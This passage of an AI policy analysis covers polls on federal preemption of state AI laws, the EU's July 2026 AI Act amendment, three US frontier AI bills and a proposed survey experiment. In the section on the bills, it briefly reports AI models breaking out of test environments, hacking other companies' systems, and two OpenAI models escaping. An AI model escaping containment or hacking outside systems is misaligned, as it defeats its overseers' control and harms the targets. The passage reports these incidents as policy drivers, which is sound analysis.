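| September 2025, Institute for Family Studies | "Passing guardrails to protect children", or "preventing states from passing their own AI laws" | 90% chose guardrails |
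| November 2025, Institute for Family Studies | Blocking state AI rules through a military spending bill | 57% oppose, 19% support |
| November 2025, Demand Progress | Whether states should be allowed to make their own AI laws | 52% yes, 35% no |

The 90 per cent figure comes from a question about which should be the higher priority for Congress, so it doesn't show that 90 per cent of Americans oppose preemption. Congress could do both. The children's option also mentioned addiction, sexual exploitation and suicide, while the other referred to state laws that could "burden tech companies and slow industry growth". A voter who supported preemption could easily choose the children first.

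When the questions didn't mention children, 52 to 57 per cent of people opposed preemption. Excluding the many who were unsure, opposition was about 75 per cent in the two Institute for Family Studies polls and 60 per cent in the Demand Progress poll. The drop from 90 per cent shows that concern about children would be a much more powerful argument than states' rights if campaigners could use it honestly.

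Even with a federal minimum standard, 56 per cent of the 1,468 people who answered a Demand Progress question thought states should be able to add their own rules, while 31 per cent thought the federal standard justified blocking state rules. No poll in the table asked about the deal on offer in 2026, in which states keep their child-safety laws and lose their frontier laws. A pollster could describe that deal to half of a sample and full preemption to the other half. If opposition were much lower in the first group, much of the resistance to preemption would turn out to be about children, and frontier laws would be more vulnerable to preemption than the headline figures suggest.

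### The European amendment of July 2026

The European Union amended its AI Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus. From 2 December 2026, the amendment bans AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, along with "nudification" apps, which make fake nude images of real people. It also postpones duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and in medical devices, until 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

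The ban wasn't the reason for the delay, though it may have made the delay easier to vote for. The European Commission had proposed the delay in November 2025 to give companies more time, and lawmakers added the ban later, after the Grok chatbot had produced a wave of fake nude images. This timing counts against a sceptic's reading that the rival prediction came true, even though a popular ban on a vivid personal harm passed together with a delay to rules that would have protected many more people.

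The amendment is also a poor test of whether concern about personal harm carries over to frontier oversight. The delayed rules mostly concern problems such as unfair hiring decisions, and they do not include the rules for the most capable general-purpose models. The Commission's powers to inspect those models and fine their developers began on schedule on 2 August 2026. That summer, European lawmakers acted on both personal harm and frontier models, while weakening the rules for risks that fall between the two.

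### The frontier bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three major frontier AI bills that were before the US Congress in early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Bill | Sponsors | Who tests the models | Main differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Lori Trahan, Democrat | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
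| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff, Democrat | Independent organisations | Developers need approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Two Democrats and one Republican | Government evaluators inside companies | Binding standards; the regulator could limit how fast capabilities grow |

Most of the SAFE AI Act would take 18 months to take effect, and it has only one Republican sponsor, far too few to pass it. Earlier bills have also moved slowly. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor.

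The sponsors have mainly cited hacking incidents, national security and expert warnings. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs points to models that "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". Celeste Maloy, the Republican sponsor, says companies should show that they've "done their homework". Don Beyer cites recent incidents and expert warnings, and none of the three mentions children.

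When Obernolte introduced the original FRONTIER Act in July, with Trahan among the cosponsors, he promised protection from catastrophic risk and continued American leadership in AI, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Schiff wrote about existential threats and rogue AI agents in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), nearly three months before he introduced the MONITOR Act. He also listed social media among the technologies Congress had failed to regulate, a comparison child-safety advocates often make.

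The timing suggests other causes as well. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) dates the change of mood in Washington to April 2026, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model and the model's hacking abilities. In July, two House members proposed an AI Kill Switch Act days after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). Events that look like small versions of a catastrophe seem to have led to frontier bills more directly than tragedies involving children did.

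Carry-over could still have helped in ways that press releases don't show. Two years of hearings about chatbots may have taught legislators to distrust AI companies, so they were ready to act when the models escaped. Weiss makes a similar claim, that children made safety part of the conversation. The timing of the bills neither confirms nor rules out this possibility.

### An experiment on carry-over

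A survey experiment could test whether the public's concern about children carries over to support for frontier rules. Researchers would randomly assign people to read one of three texts. The first would be a neutral description of AI. The second would be a true account of a teenager's death after long use of a chatbot, ending with a call for age limits. The third would give the same account but end with the point that companies release powerful models without independent testing and a call for the law to require it. Trippenbach and colleagues think campaigners must make this link deliberately for concern to carry over, and comparing responses to the last two texts would test that claim.

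Everyone would then answer questions about rules for children's chatbots and about named frontier rules, such as testing before release and a power to block models. The useful summary would be:

carry-over = treatment effect on support for frontier rules ÷ treatment effect on support for child-safety rules

If a story about personal harm raised support for child-safety rules on chatbots by 6 points and support for frontier rules by 1.5, carry-over, the ratio of the second effect to the first, would be 0.25. This ratio becomes unreliable when the first effect is close to zero, so researchers should also report both effects. They should ask a random half of respondents about the frontier rules first, because people who have just endorsed one rule may endorse the next to be consistent. Since most people already support testing, the survey should also ask whether frontier oversight is urgent.

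Researchers could test whether a narrow law satisfies people by truthfully telling half of each group that several states have passed laws on chatbots and children. If the rival prediction is right, people who read the story and then heard about these laws should be less likely to call frontier oversight urgent than people who read only the story. If half of people would otherwise call it urgent, an 80% chance of detecting a drop of 4 percentage points would require about 2,500 people in each of the six groups, or 15,000 in all. At $2.50 per respondent, that would cost about $37,500.

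The survey would not test how legislators choose policy tools. An organisation that already briefs lawmakers could test this by randomly assigning offices to hear first about either a child's case or an escaped model. It could then record which bills each lawmaker supports over the following year and whether those bills require testing or audits. ControlAI has held hundreds of such meetings, so reaching enough lawmakers is feasible.
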